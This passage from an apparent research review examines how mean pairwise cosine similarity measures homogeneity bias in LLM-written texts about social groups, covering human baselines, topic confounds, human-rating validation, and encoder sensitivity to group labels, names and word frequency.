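Showing that generators are more uniform than people requires human answers to the same prompts. People asked for a metaphor for time might also choose the river very often, since it is one of the oldest. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, and they did not use the results.

Davey and colleagues provide the closest substitute. They used the same encoder as Jiang and colleagues but different prompts, taking 390 in 13 languages from a volunteer-written collection. Answers from two people had an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different generators.

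The average similarity between two people's answers is far above 0.11. If unrelated answers in this collection also score about 0.11, the increase over that baseline for two people is roughly 85% of the increase for two different generators. The remaining difference of 0.093 is evidence of a real hivemind effect. It appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike.

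Length could still explain part of the difference in similarity, because the generators' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from one generator by cutting every answer to 500 characters. With the BGE-M3 encoder, the difference fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. They did not report the same check for answers from different generators, which are the fairer comparison with answers from different people.

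### Hardship in ChatGPT's texts

A comparison between social groups depends less on such a reference point. Lee and colleagues compared each text only with others from the same prompt. If the prompt adds the same amount to every group's score, that amount cancels when they subtract one group's score from another's. It does not cancel if naming a group in the prompt leads the generator to a narrower range of topics for some groups than for others.

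Lee and colleagues looked for this with a structural topic model, which finds topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. They first removed the words that came from the prompts, such as "Hispanic" and "woman", and settled on 15 topics. The two most common topics were about hardship, with typical words such as "adversity" and "barrier".

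Hardship was the main topic of 41.9% of the texts about African Americans but 3.6% of those about White Americans. To test whether this explained the higher cosines, the researchers used their two follow-up studies, the one in which they told ChatGPT not to mention hardship and the one about a chef cooking for a loved one.

| Group | Texts mainly about hardship | Gap, original prompts | Gap, hardship excluded | Gap, cooking stories |
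|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 41.9% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Asian Americans | 26.2% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic Americans | 18.7% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| White Americans | 3.6% | – | – | – |

The gaps are differences from White Americans, measured in standard deviations. The gaps for the cooking stories are converted from the published *t* values. Each set of texts has its own standard deviation, so small differences between columns mean little.

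The instruction cut the share of texts about the three minority groups that contained "adversity" or "barrier" from 24.8% to 3.0%. The gaps for African and Asian Americans roughly halved, which suggests that hardship accounted for a good part of them. But the gap for Hispanic Americans grew, so hardship cannot be the whole explanation. The instruction may also have changed other features of the texts, and a story about overcoming prejudice need not contain either word.

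Lee and colleagues also compared the original texts within each hardship topic, and texts about all three minority groups were again more alike than texts about White Americans. This comparison is less reliable because ChatGPT wrote only about 460 texts about White Americans in the two topics combined. After the largest possible correction for pairs that share a text, the *t* values would still be at least 2.6 for the more common topic but could fall to between 0.8 and 2.0 for the other. The hardship texts about White Americans may also come from an unusual mix of formats, such as tragic stories.

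The researchers conclude that shared topics explain only part of the bias, and that similar meaning or sentence structure may explain the rest.

### A common topic can lower the score

A topic that comes up often does not necessarily make a set of texts more alike. Suppose a generator wrote about only two topics, hardship and family. If 42% of the texts about one group were on hardship, 49% of the pairs would combine a hardship text with a family text. If only 4% of the texts about another group were on hardship, about 8% of the pairs would be mixed. Mixed pairs usually have lower cosines, so the texts about the first group would look more varied.

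This may be why the gap for Hispanic Americans grew when Lee and colleagues excluded stories about hardship. If the remaining stories had much in common, removing the hardship stories would have left a more uniform set.

H depends on how concentrated the texts are across all topics. In the topic shares Lee and colleagues report, a group's five most common topics covered 70% of the texts for White Americans, 68% for African Americans, 57% for Asian Americans and 54% for Hispanic Americans. From the full set of shares, one can estimate that two random texts about the same group have the same main topic roughly 12–14% of the time for African and White Americans and 8–10% for Asian and Hispanic Americans.

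Texts about White Americans were the least alike of the four groups, although the topic shares suggested they would be about as alike as those about African Americans and more alike than those about the other two groups. Topic concentration therefore doesn't seem to have produced the race gaps, but these shares combine all 13 text formats, whereas the cosines compare texts within one format. ChatGPT could have used many topics overall for Hispanic Americans and still have written nearly all its biographies of them about one topic. Topic shares for each format would settle this.

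### Is topic a confound or part of the bias?

If controlling for topic halved a gap between groups, some researchers would say the lost half was never homogeneity bias, while others would say the control had removed half of the bias.

Controlling for topic is most clearly justified when someone other than the model chose the topics. In a study of real chatbot conversations, for example, users might ask about immigration more often when they mention Hispanic Americans. The answers about Hispanic Americans would then be more alike because of the questions. Comparing answers on the same topic would remove that effect.

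In the founding study, the prompts let ChatGPT choose the topic. A generator that makes two in five of its texts about African Americans accounts of hardship is portraying the group in a limited way, and a reader would notice the repetition. Controlling for topic would leave out this repetition, just as comparing men's and women's pay only within the same job can show equal pay at a company that rarely promotes women.

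*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) similarly argues that researchers studying the loss of diversity in AI writing in general need to know which topics gain or lose prominence, because an overall loss of diversity does not show what has disappeared. The study asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question, and tracked 48 topics before and after post-training, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The paper presents the topic tracking as an addition to the usual diversity scores. By the same reasoning, the hardship figures for social groups would be a result in their own right.

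Topic choice contributes to homogeneity bias only when it makes one group's texts more concentrated than another's. A generator that wrote mostly about hardship for one group, and just as often about business success for another, would stereotype both groups without portraying either as more uniform.

A comparison within topics can still help show whether a generator varies characters and events equally when it writes the same kind of story about two groups. The cooking stories suggest that ChatGPT did not. But even stories about "a chef preparing a special meal" can differ in subject. If half of the Hispanic chefs made tamales while the White chefs made twenty different dishes, the gap in similarity would again come from a shared topic, in this case the dish.

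### Reporting both parts

Researchers do not have to choose between the two readings, because they can split a gap into a part that comes from topic concentration and a part that comes from similarity at a given level of concentration. For one group's texts,

H = *SW* + (1 − *S*)*B*

where *S* is the share of pairs in which both texts have the same topic, *W* is the average cosine of those pairs, and *B* is the average cosine of pairs with different topics. The gap between two groups is then exactly

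gap = Δ*S* × (*W̄* − *B̄*) + *S̄* × Δ*W* + (1 − *S̄*) × Δ*B*

where Δ is the difference between the groups and a bar marks the average of their two values. The first term is the contribution of topic concentration. The second comes from greater similarity within topics, and the third from greater similarity across topics.

| Invented example | *S* | *W* | *B* | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
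| Group 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.816 |

The gap is 0.024. Topic concentration contributes 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.018, and similarity within topics contributes 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. Readers who consider topic choice part of the bias can use the full 0.024, and those who consider it a confound can use 0.006.

*B* is similar to a same-prompt floor calculated for each group, except that it uses topics instead of ideas. A higher *B* for one group may be due to stock phrases that recur across topics, or to the effect of the group words themselves on the encoder's output.

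Hardship stories may be more alike than family stories no matter whom they describe. If so, a group with more hardship stories would have a higher *W* even if the generator treated both groups identically within each topic. To avoid this, a researcher can calculate *W* separately for each topic and average the results using the same topic weights for both groups. This requires enough texts about each group in every topic, and the founding study has too few about hardship among White Americans.

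Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) similarly splits into variety within topics and differences between topic centroids if the researcher weights each topic by its number of texts.

Either split depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. With a single topic, the whole gap is within-topic, and with hundreds of topics, much of it may move to the concentration term. Lee and colleagues considered models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 topics before choosing 15. Reporting the split for several of these models would show whether the conclusion depends on the number of topics.

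## Meaning and style: what human readers say the score tracks

Two texts of the same length on the same topic can differ in meaning and in style. Researchers compare cosines with human readers' judgments to find out which of these differences affects the cosine.

Researchers usually have readers rate how alike the two texts in each pair are, then correlate the ratings with the cosines. Most use a rank correlation, which is 1 if the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the ratings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Only the order matters, so adding 0.3 to every cosine would leave the correlation unchanged.

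Another approach is to have people write deliberately varied or repetitive sets of texts, then check whether the score distinguishes the two.

### Different ideas or different words

According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), the first systematic evaluation of diversity measures for generated text was *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). Tevet and Berant gave crowdworkers three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening. For each item, a worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then picked one and rephrased it five times.

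One item was the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set included the answers "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while the rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The wording varies in both sets, but only the varied set contains answers with different meanings.

The table shows how well three measures separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. The Sentence-BERT measure is mean pairwise cosine (H) with the sign reversed. The distinct-word-sequences measure is the share of a set's word sequences that are unique. Human readers rated the diversity of each whole set from 1 to 5.

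| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human readers | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

There are only two kinds of set, so even a measure that separated them perfectly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.87, unless many of its scores were tied. The readers therefore separated the sets of story endings almost perfectly, and Sentence-BERT did nearly as well. On replies, the readers did only slightly better than Sentence-BERT.

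The first row shows a problem with the test. Workers tried to vary their wording in both kinds of set, but the rephrased sets repeated more words, so a measure could do fairly well just by detecting shared words. Tevet and Berant removed this clue from a larger collection of 6,000 sets. They sorted the sets by their share of distinct word sequences, divided them into groups of 40 and drew equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. In the 3,000 sets that remained, the share of distinct word sequences no longer distinguished the two kinds.

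With wording matched in this way, Sentence-BERT's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 for continuations. Shared wording had therefore contributed to the correlations, but most of their strength remained. The correlations for BERTScore, which compares texts token by token using the masked-model encoder RoBERTa, fell much more, from 0.54–0.60 to 0.33–0.35. This is another reason to prefer a similarity-trained encoder for measuring ideas.

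Tevet and Berant also had models write sets of responses at different temperatures. A measure based on distinct word sequences tracked temperature more closely than one based on Sentence-BERT, and at least as closely as human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Their models are old, but if this holds for newer ones, Lee's experiment with sampling settings may have changed how GPT-4o mini phrased its stories more than how it portrayed people.

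### Ninety pairs of chatbot answers

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked readers to judge meaning and form separately. They selected 90 pairs of answers to the same prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, covering a wide range of cosines but leaving out the extremes. They edited some answers to vary features such as headings and bullet points without changing the content.

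Eight people took part, and three of them rated each pair on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated the same pairs for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written, including layout, sentence construction and tone). The table shows the rank correlation of each rating with three automatic measures. The whole-text cosine comes from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder built from a large language model.

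| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text cosine | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching | 0.593 | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.325 |

Whole-text cosine correlated moderately with readers' ratings of similarity in meaning, but not significantly with their ratings of similarity in form. Meaning mattered most to readers' overall ratings, but among pairs with similar meaning ratings, those more alike in form still tended to get higher overall ratings.

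Disagreement between readers limits how high these correlations can go. Two readers' ratings of meaning for the same pairs correlated at only 0.445, so even a perfect measure of meaning would have an estimated correlation of about 0.84 with the average of three ratings. The cosine's correlation was half that. Readers agreed much more about form, with a correlation of 0.688, so noisy ratings cannot explain why the cosine did so poorly on form.

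Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found closer agreement. Eleven people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully different or not, and cosine distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority label. The test was probably easier, because some of the pairs came from prompts that asked for different answers, which probably made the contrasts clearer, and because a majority vote of 11 people is less noisy than an average of three.

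The correlation also depended on the task. It was 0.43 for questions with one correct answer and 0.79 for creative writing, although each type of task had only 15 pairs. Jain and colleagues recommend using language models as judges and telling them what counts as a difference in each task. The judges' correlations were 0.90 to 0.94 overall but 0.67 to 0.87 for creative writing, so they had no clear advantage over cosine on the kind of text that most studies of homogeneity bias use.

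### Matching sentence by sentence

Qiu and colleagues' sentence matching uses the same encoder as their whole-text cosine, but encodes each sentence separately:

1. For each sentence in text A, find the highest cosine it has with any sentence in text B. Average these values to get *P*.
2. Do the same for each sentence in text B, comparing it with text A, to get *R*.
3. Combine the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

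Suppose A has two sentences whose best matches in B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, so *P* is 0.7. If B has three sentences whose best matches in A have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, *R* is 0.6 and the score is 0.65. The third sentence of B has no good counterpart in A, which lowers the score. If a single vector represented each whole text, their shared subject could easily hide that sentence.

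The correlation with rated meaning was 0.606 for sentence matching (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.72) and 0.417 for whole-text cosine (0.22 to 0.59). Because both measures scored the same 90 pairs, the overlap between these intervals is a poor test of the difference. If the two measures correlated with each other about as strongly here as they did on a larger set of pairs (0.646), the difference is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

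Whole-text cosine and sentence matching can lead to opposite conclusions. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The average distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when measured by whole-text cosine but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. The models' answers also came to differ more in length, which may explain some of the rise, since a long answer contains sentences that have no counterpart in a short one.

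Sentence matching can also score two long texts higher than two short ones just because they are longer, since the best match among ten sentences will usually be closer than the best match among three. It would add little to the founding study of homogeneity bias, because the ChatGPT texts in that study averaged 27 words and some were a single sentence.

### A high cosine and a middling rating

One of Qiu and colleagues' pairs is two answers to a request for an example of a linear graph, which in mathematics means a chain of points joined by lines. Their cosine similarity is 0.852. The three readers gave the pair 4, 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning, an average of 3, and all three gave it 1 for form.

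The first answer is long and has headings. It describes a chain of four points, lists their properties, and covers applications and related kinds of graph. It correctly says that each endpoint has one line attached. The second answer is short and describes a chain of five points labeled A to E. It says that every point has two lines attached, which is true of a closed loop but not of a chain.

The answers share a subject, a kind of example and many technical terms, which probably explains the high cosine. Their definitions differ, and the first answer covers much more material. The cosine is hard to interpret by itself because answers to one prompt often score high even when their ideas differ, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' same-prompt floor. The readers also disagreed about how close the meanings were. Qiu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so the example does not show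 how often such mismatches occur.

### Grammar and layout

Qiu and colleagues also tested which features of a text are associated with a high cosine, using 500 pairs from the same collection. For each feature, they measured how similar the two answers in each pair were and correlated that similarity with the cosine. The last column gives the correlation between feature similarity and rated form for the 90 pairs that people judged.

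| Feature on which the answers are similar | Correlation with cosine | Correlation with rated form |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes | 0.535 | 0.274 |
| Mix of grammatical relations, such as subject and object | 0.529 | 0.175 |
| Number of paragraphs per 100 words | 0.392 | 0.388 |
| Mix of function words, such as articles and pronouns | 0.389 | 0.246 |
| Use of lists | 0.139 | 0.590 |
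| Length | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Use of headings | −0.020 | 0.389 |

Pairs with similar grammar tended to have high cosines. Lists and headings strongly affected how readers rated form but had little bearing on the cosine. Paragraphing, unlike those layout features, did matter to the cosine. Two other encoders gave broadly similar results.

These correlations do not prove that similar grammar raises the cosine. Two answers that make the same points often use similar sentences, and similarity in word classes also correlated at 0.291 with rated meaning. To show an effect of style, a study would need to change the style and content of a text separately.

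Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small encoder, F2LLM-v2-80M, on 8,327 test texts. For each text, a language model had written a near-copy with one altered fact and a faithful rewrite in a different style. In one near-copy of a physics abstract, a magnesium surface became a beryllium surface. In 99.58% of cases, the near-copy had a higher cosine with the original than the faithful rewrite did. The average cosine was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

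Length accounts for some of this difference. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and the near-copies' lead was 0.119 among the quarter of rewrites that had grown least, compared with 0.217 among the quarter that had grown most. Rewrites in the quarter that had grown least could still be up to three and a half times as long as the originals, so the test does not isolate style.

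The same encoder made very few errors when the texts differed in more than one detail. On a separate collection of texts, each rewritten in several styles, it gave a higher cosine to two versions of the same text than to two different texts in 99.87% of comparisons. Shared wording can therefore outweigh a changed detail, but it doesn't usually outweigh a change of subject.

In a study of how a generator portrays people, the changed detail may be the important one. Two stories that share a template probably have a high cosine even if their heroes are very different people. If a generator relied on such templates for Hispanic characters and wrote more freely about White characters, the Hispanic stories would have a higher H because their wording was more uniform, even if the characters were portrayed as just as varied.

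Researchers could check for this by adapting Tevet and Berant's matching method. They would divide each group's stories into small sets, match the sets across groups on their share of distinct word sequences, and compare H again. If the gap between groups disappeared, repeated wording would be the most likely explanation. If it remained, sentence structure could still be responsible, because the sets are matched only on wording.

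Layout is a smaller concern in the existing studies of 30-word and 50-word stories, because stories that short have little room for headings or lists. In longer chatbot answers, the cosine could miss uniform layout that readers notice at once, such as a numbered list in every answer about one group.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, treat embeddings as a mixture of meaning and style, so they used general encoders alongside others designed to capture style. In their experiment with 200 short-story writers, stories by participants with access to an AI assistant shared hardly more wording with one another than stories by participants who wrote alone, but they were more alike by most of the embedding measures. Repeated phrases therefore cannot fully explain a high cosine similarity, although similar narrative structure or style could.

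### Why length hardly seems to matter here

Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.075 between the cosine and how similar two texts were in length. This does not necessarily contradict Liu and Shu's finding that longer texts have higher cosines, because Liu and Shu's truncation test changed the length of both texts together.

The cosine between two texts can depend heavily on how long both are, even when it hardly depends on whether their lengths match. Qiu and colleagues' measure is based on the difference in length, so it has the same value for a pair of 10-word comments as for a pair of 150-word comments. With an encoder such as DeBERTa, however, the longer pair will usually have the higher cosine.

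The encoders also differ. Liu and Shu found almost no length effect with mpnet, but they did not test Qwen3-Embedding-8B. One could check that encoder for a length effect by correlating the cosine with the average length of the two answers in each pair. The correlation of 0.075 is not evidence that comparisons between groups are free of length effects.

### Accuracy for each social group

A high correlation with human ratings would not show that a cosine is fair to every social group. Suppose an encoder's cosines follow the true similarity of texts perfectly, with a standard deviation of 0.03, except that the encoder adds 0.01 to the cosine of every pair about one of two groups. The correlation with true similarity would still be exactly 1 within each group and about 0.99 over an equal mix of pairs from both. Yet the extra 0.01 is about as large as the gap in raw cosine between ChatGPT's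 texts about African and White Americans.

The rating studies by Tevet and Berant, Qiu and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues used general prompts and did not compare social groups. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) is a little closer to such a comparison because it covers comments from several news sites. Readers rated pairs of comments from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings and the cosine of BERT embeddings averaged 0.50 across sites and models. But a news site's commenters are not the kind of social group at issue, and an average correlation would not show whether one site's comments score too high.

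A proper test would compare the cosines of pairs that have the same human rating but describe different groups. If pairs about Hispanic women consistently had higher cosines than equally rated pairs about White men, the encoder would be scoring the groups unequally. The encoder should process the original texts, but the readers should see them with names and group labels removed, because people may also perceive some groups as more uniform.

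Such a study is feasible. If the cosine is as loosely related to the ratings as Qiu and colleagues found, about 120 pairs per group, with no text in more than one pair, would give an 80% chance of detecting an unfair difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Detecting a difference one third that size would take about nine times as many pairs. Several readers would also need to rate each pair, because when ratings are noisy, pairs with equal ratings can still differ in true similarity. A real difference between the groups' texts could then look like an error in the encoder.

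## Group words and unequal treatment by the encoder

Texts about a social group usually contain words that identify it, such as the label "Hispanic", a pronoun or a typical first name. These words can raise the cosine similarity between two stories whose characters have nothing else in common. They bias a comparison between groups if the generator uses them more consistently for one group than for another, or if the encoder responds more strongly to one group's words.

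### Repeated labels

Consider four headlines:

- Hispanic teacher fixes bicycles
- Hispanic pilot grows tomatoes
- Hispanic lawyer plays chess
- Hispanic baker climbs mountains

Suppose an encoder adds up one vector of length 1 per word, and the vectors for different words are at right angles. Each headline has four words and shares only "Hispanic" with the others, so every cosine is 1/4 and H is 0.25. Deleting "Hispanic" from the last two headlines leaves only one of the six pairs with a shared word, so H falls to 0.25 / 6, or about 0.04, even though the people and their hobbies are the same.

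In a large set where a share *p* of the texts contains the label, both texts contain it in about *p*² of the pairs. If sharing the label raises a pair's cosine by δ, the label adds δ*p*² to H. If 90% of the texts about one group contain its label, compared with 50% for another group, the difference in H is 0.56δ. A δ of 0.018 would then produce a gap of 0.01, roughly the founding study's gap between African and White Americans.

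Lee and colleagues print ten random pairs of stories about White American men, which suggest that δ could be this large with BERT. The average cosine is 0.892 for the four pairs in which both stories call the character a White American man, and 0.863 for the six in which only one does. But with only ten pairs, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the same direction about 6% of the time. A high score also doesn't require a shared label, since neither story in the most similar pair about African American men mentions the character's race.

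### Removing the group words

Lee and colleagues ran a pre-registered check on the effect of group words. They deleted all words that signal race or gender, removed punctuation, and encoded the texts with BERT again.

| Gap in standard deviations | Original texts | Group words removed |
|---|---|---|
| African minus White Americans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Asian minus White Americans | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Hispanic minus White Americans | 0.18 | 0.18 |
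| Women minus men | 0.037 | 0.073 |

The race gaps hardly changed, so repeated labels do not explain them, at least with BERT. The gender gap doubled. Among White Americans it went from zero to about 0.04, judging by the published *z* value. The gender gaps among African and Asian Americans could have been noise in the original texts, but they are now at least 2.5 standard errors from zero, even after the largest correction for pairs that share a text.

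Group words may therefore have made the gender gap look smaller than it was. But removing punctuation could also have caused the change, because full stops strongly affect the dimension that dominates BERT's cosines. Removing the punctuation and the group words in separate tests would distinguish their effects.

Deleting group words also leaves traces in the text. "An African American man woke up" becomes something like "an woke up", and every story that introduced its main character this way has the same grammatical gap. Lee and colleagues do not list the words they removed, and they do not mention first names, which can identify a group just as clearly.

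### First names

*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) tested how strongly names affect 14 encoders. In the opening example, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second story has the same plot, but the hero is called Jelani. In a third, Alejandro eats the bird. Thirteen encoders gave the two Alejandro stories a higher cosine similarity than the two stories with the same plot. The example exaggerates the effect of the name, because the Alejandro stories also share the phrase "the injured bird" and several other words.

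Their main experiment avoids this problem. They took short summaries of books, made 20 copies of each with randomly chosen character names, and averaged the cosine similarities between copies of the same summary. An encoder unaffected by names would give an average of 1. With mpnet, the average was 0.815 when only the characters' names changed.

Names have a surprisingly large influence for such a small part of a summary. One reason may be that a name appearing in both halves of a training pair often helps the encoder match them.

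Manchanda and Shivaswamy repeated the experiment with names from one country at a time, using summaries that mention no places or nationalities.

| Encoder | Spanish names | French names | Indian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.816 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.828 |
| DistilUSE (multilingual) | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Gemini | 0.930 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

The plots are the same in every column, yet texts with Indian names score as the most varied with mpnet and the least varied with DistilUSE. The difference of 0.026 between Spanish and Indian names with mpnet is about as large as GPT-4o mini's race gap in the study with 200 templates. Some of this difference may come from the lists of names, which the researchers did not match for variety. The French list, for example, includes Jean-Baptiste, Jean-Pierre and Jean-Paul. But every encoder was given the same lists,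 so they can't explain why the order of the countries changes between encoders.

The names a generator gives its characters also affect H. If most of its Hispanic heroines are called Maria but its White heroines have twenty different names, the Hispanic stories will have a higher H. This is a real lack of variety, but a less serious one than giving all the heroines the same job.

Researchers can remove names before encoding. Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote ten sets of three texts. In each set, the second text had the same meaning as the first but different names, and the third had the same names but a different meaning. Mpnet gave a pair with the same meaning a higher cosine than a pair with the same names in only 19% of comparisons. After a language model deleted the names, the figure was 98%. On a collection of news summaries, deletion raised the correlation between mpnet's scores and human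 ratings from 0.26 to 0.34, but lowered it for voyage-3-lite, a commercial encoder, from 0.36 to 0.32.

### Does naming White men hide part of the bias?

Every prompt in the founding study named a race and a gender, including "White" and "man", which speakers usually leave unsaid. Linguists call such categories "unmarked". According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), researchers extended the idea from grammar to social groups, where whiteness and masculinity are often unspoken norms.

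Lee and colleagues argue that the explicit labels lead them to underestimate the bias. Texts that explicitly call someone White are a narrow subset of writing about White people, so a generator that draws on them should produce stories that are more alike than its stories about White people in general. The many printed stories about privilege or diversity fit this argument, as does the concentration of topics among the texts about White Americans.

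However, an unusual label could also make stories less alike. If ChatGPT sometimes responds to "White American man" with a story about privilege and sometimes writes a story that doesn't reflect the label, the mixture lowers H and makes the race gap look too large. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) attributes some unexpected race results in another kind of bias test to markedness, meaning that sentences naming a usually unnamed group are a poor match for a model's training text. That explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't predict whether the label would raise or lower H.

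Studies that use faces provide a rough test of Lee and colleagues' claim, because their prompts contain no group labels. If the claim is right, the gaps should be larger with faces than with labels. The founding study and Lee's study of sampling settings both report results for mpnet, so at least the encoder is the same.

| Gap with mpnet | Written labels, gpt-3.5-turbo | Faces, GPT-4o mini (two default runs) |
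|---|---|---|
| Black or African American minus White | 0.49 | 0.25 and 0.16 |
| Women minus men | 0.09 | 0.43 and 0.43 |

The gender gap fits the prediction, but the race gap contradicts it. The two studies also used different generators and prompts, so neither result is conclusive.

A direct test would compare stories about "a White American man" with stories about "an American man" from the same generator. The unlabeled stories should have a lower H if the argument is correct. Researchers would need to check the race of the characters, because making some of the unlabeled men Black or Asian would also lower H.

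*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) compared love stories about a nurse that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with and without the nurse's gender specified. When no gender was specified, the nurse was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. Stories that began by identifying the nurse as female were similar, while those that began by identifying the nurse as male had more same-sex couples. For nurses, "woman" is therefore the unmarked category, so researchers cannot assume that "man" is the default in every prompt. The experiment measured how the typical story changed, but not whether specifying gender makes stories more alike.

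### Frequent and rare words

The encoder may also treat groups unequally because some groups' words appeared more often in its training data. BERT's cosines understate the similarity of frequent words, whose vectors spread more widely than those of rare words. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing ten vectors of that word. The correlation between a word's frequency and this radius was 0.62.

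*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) looked for the same pattern in country names. The rarest tenth of the names had an average cosine of 0.610 with one another, and the most frequent tenth had 0.582. Haiti had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, compared with 21 for France. Frequency still explained 9% of the variation in average cosine when all the names appeared in identical sentences, so the difference does not come only from what people write about each country.

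Countries with higher economic output were named more often in BERT's training data, with a correlation of 0.82. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports similar correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 in two large, newer collections of image captions.

BERT breaks names outside its vocabulary into pieces, and the direction of the effect can depend on how those pieces are used. Averaging the pieces made these names more alike than whole names (0.668 against 0.628), but using only the first piece made them less alike (0.589 against 0.625).

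First names show a similar pattern. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) placed 3,757 American first names in the same 1,000 sentences, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". They then calculated the mean pairwise cosine of each name's 1,000 vectors. Rarer names had higher means in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, with rank correlations between name frequency and mean cosine ranging from −0.52 to −0.76.

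The rare names disproportionately belong to women and minorities. The median number of appearances in Wikipedia was 28,455 for White men's names and 1,566 for Black women's. BERT has a single token for 62% of the White men's names and 8% of the Black women's. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a separate finding about how names change between layers because of a coding error, but the error did not affect the result described here.

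If frequency has the same effect on whole texts, it would make texts about minorities look more alike, which is what the founding study reports. The direct effect should be small. In two 30-token texts that each contain a label once, only one of the 900 token pairs consists of the two labels. Raising the cosine of that pair by 0.03, about the difference between rare and frequent countries, would add about 0.00003 to the average. But an encoder also mixes information about the label into the vectors of the surrounding words, so the total effect could be much larger, as it evidently is for names in mpnet.

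If the group labels caused this effect, removing them would eliminate most of it, but the race gaps remained after the labels were removed. Personal names and other words that are more common in stories about one group, such as those for dishes and festivals, could still affect the similarity scores. No simple correction is available. When Zhou and colleagues added word frequency to cosine as a predictor of human similarity ratings, the variance explained rose from 44.3% to 44.6%.

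These results come from single-word vectors in older models not trained to compare texts. The book summaries suggest that the pattern may not hold for mpnet. Indian names are probably rarer than Spanish or French ones in its English training data, yet they made the summaries look more varied.

### Group information in current encoders

Embeddings from current encoders still contain a lot of information about social groups. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed university applicants' resumes, essays, letters and transcripts. Given the embeddings of a randomly chosen woman and man, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

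Such information does not bias H if it contributes equally to every group's score. Suppose, however, that texts about women have a component of 0.2 along a direction for gender, texts about men have a component of −0.1, and both sets have an average cosine of 0.5 in all other directions. Then

H(women) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.520

H(men) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The stories are equally varied apart from gender, but the encoder produces a gap of 0.015. This could happen if an encoder represented men as the default, placing "woman" farther from the average person than "man".

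Some evidence suggests that CLIP, an encoder for images and text, treats White as the default race. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well photographs match the captions "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". For White people, the caption without a race matched better in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases in three sets of photographs. It matched better less often for Black and Asian people. The default is weak, since even for White people the caption that mentions race matched better about half the time or more.

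Earlier studies also found gender differences in text encoders for search, which often score documents about men higher than female or neutral versions. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, traced this sensitivity to the vectors that the encoder assigns to words before it processes context. A few components in later layers then carry information about both gender and matching words, which makes it hard to remove the gender signal without also affecting relevance scores.

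*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found strong gender stereotypes in two recent encoders, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. Job advertisements that emphasize qualities such as assertiveness were closer to male words, and those that emphasize care for others were closer to female words, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45.

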